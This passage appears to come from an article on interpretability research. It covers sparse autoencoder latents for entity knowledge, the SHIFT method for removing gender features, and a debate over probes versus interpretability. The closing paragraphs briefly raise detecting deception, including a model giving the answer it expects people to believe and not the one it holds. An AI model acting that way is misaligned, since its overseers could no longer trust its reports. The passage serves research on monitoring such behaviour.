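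Google DeepMind describes how researchers using sparse autoencoders to study false statements came across latents that are active on people and things the model knows facts about. Increasing or decreasing these latents could make the model invent an answer when it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question it could have answered. The researchers had not been looking for a distinction between what the model knows about and what it doesn't, and they could use it without explaining the rest of the model.

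Such a discovery is most useful where simpler methods don't work. In the 2023 dialogue, one participant suggested watching whether neurons associated with murder or deception activate while a model answers an innocent question. The sceptics replied that a linear probe trained to detect deception would probably do this better. But training a probe requires labelled examples, which nobody has for some properties.

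Sam Marks, who supervised the CHIVE study, thinks interpretability has the most to offer in such cases. He helped develop a method called SHIFT, which he and his colleagues tried on a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when it should not have. They identified the latents related to gender and removed them, without needing labelled data that separated gender from the property they wanted to classify. Marks argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already.

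Deleting gendered words from the text later worked well on the same task, and he accepts that this makes the result less impressive. He maintains that harder versions of the problem will arise, for example when developers need to know whether a model is giving the answer it believes or the answer it expects people to believe. A critic thought developers could probably usually collect the necessary data if they put as much effort into that as into interpretability.
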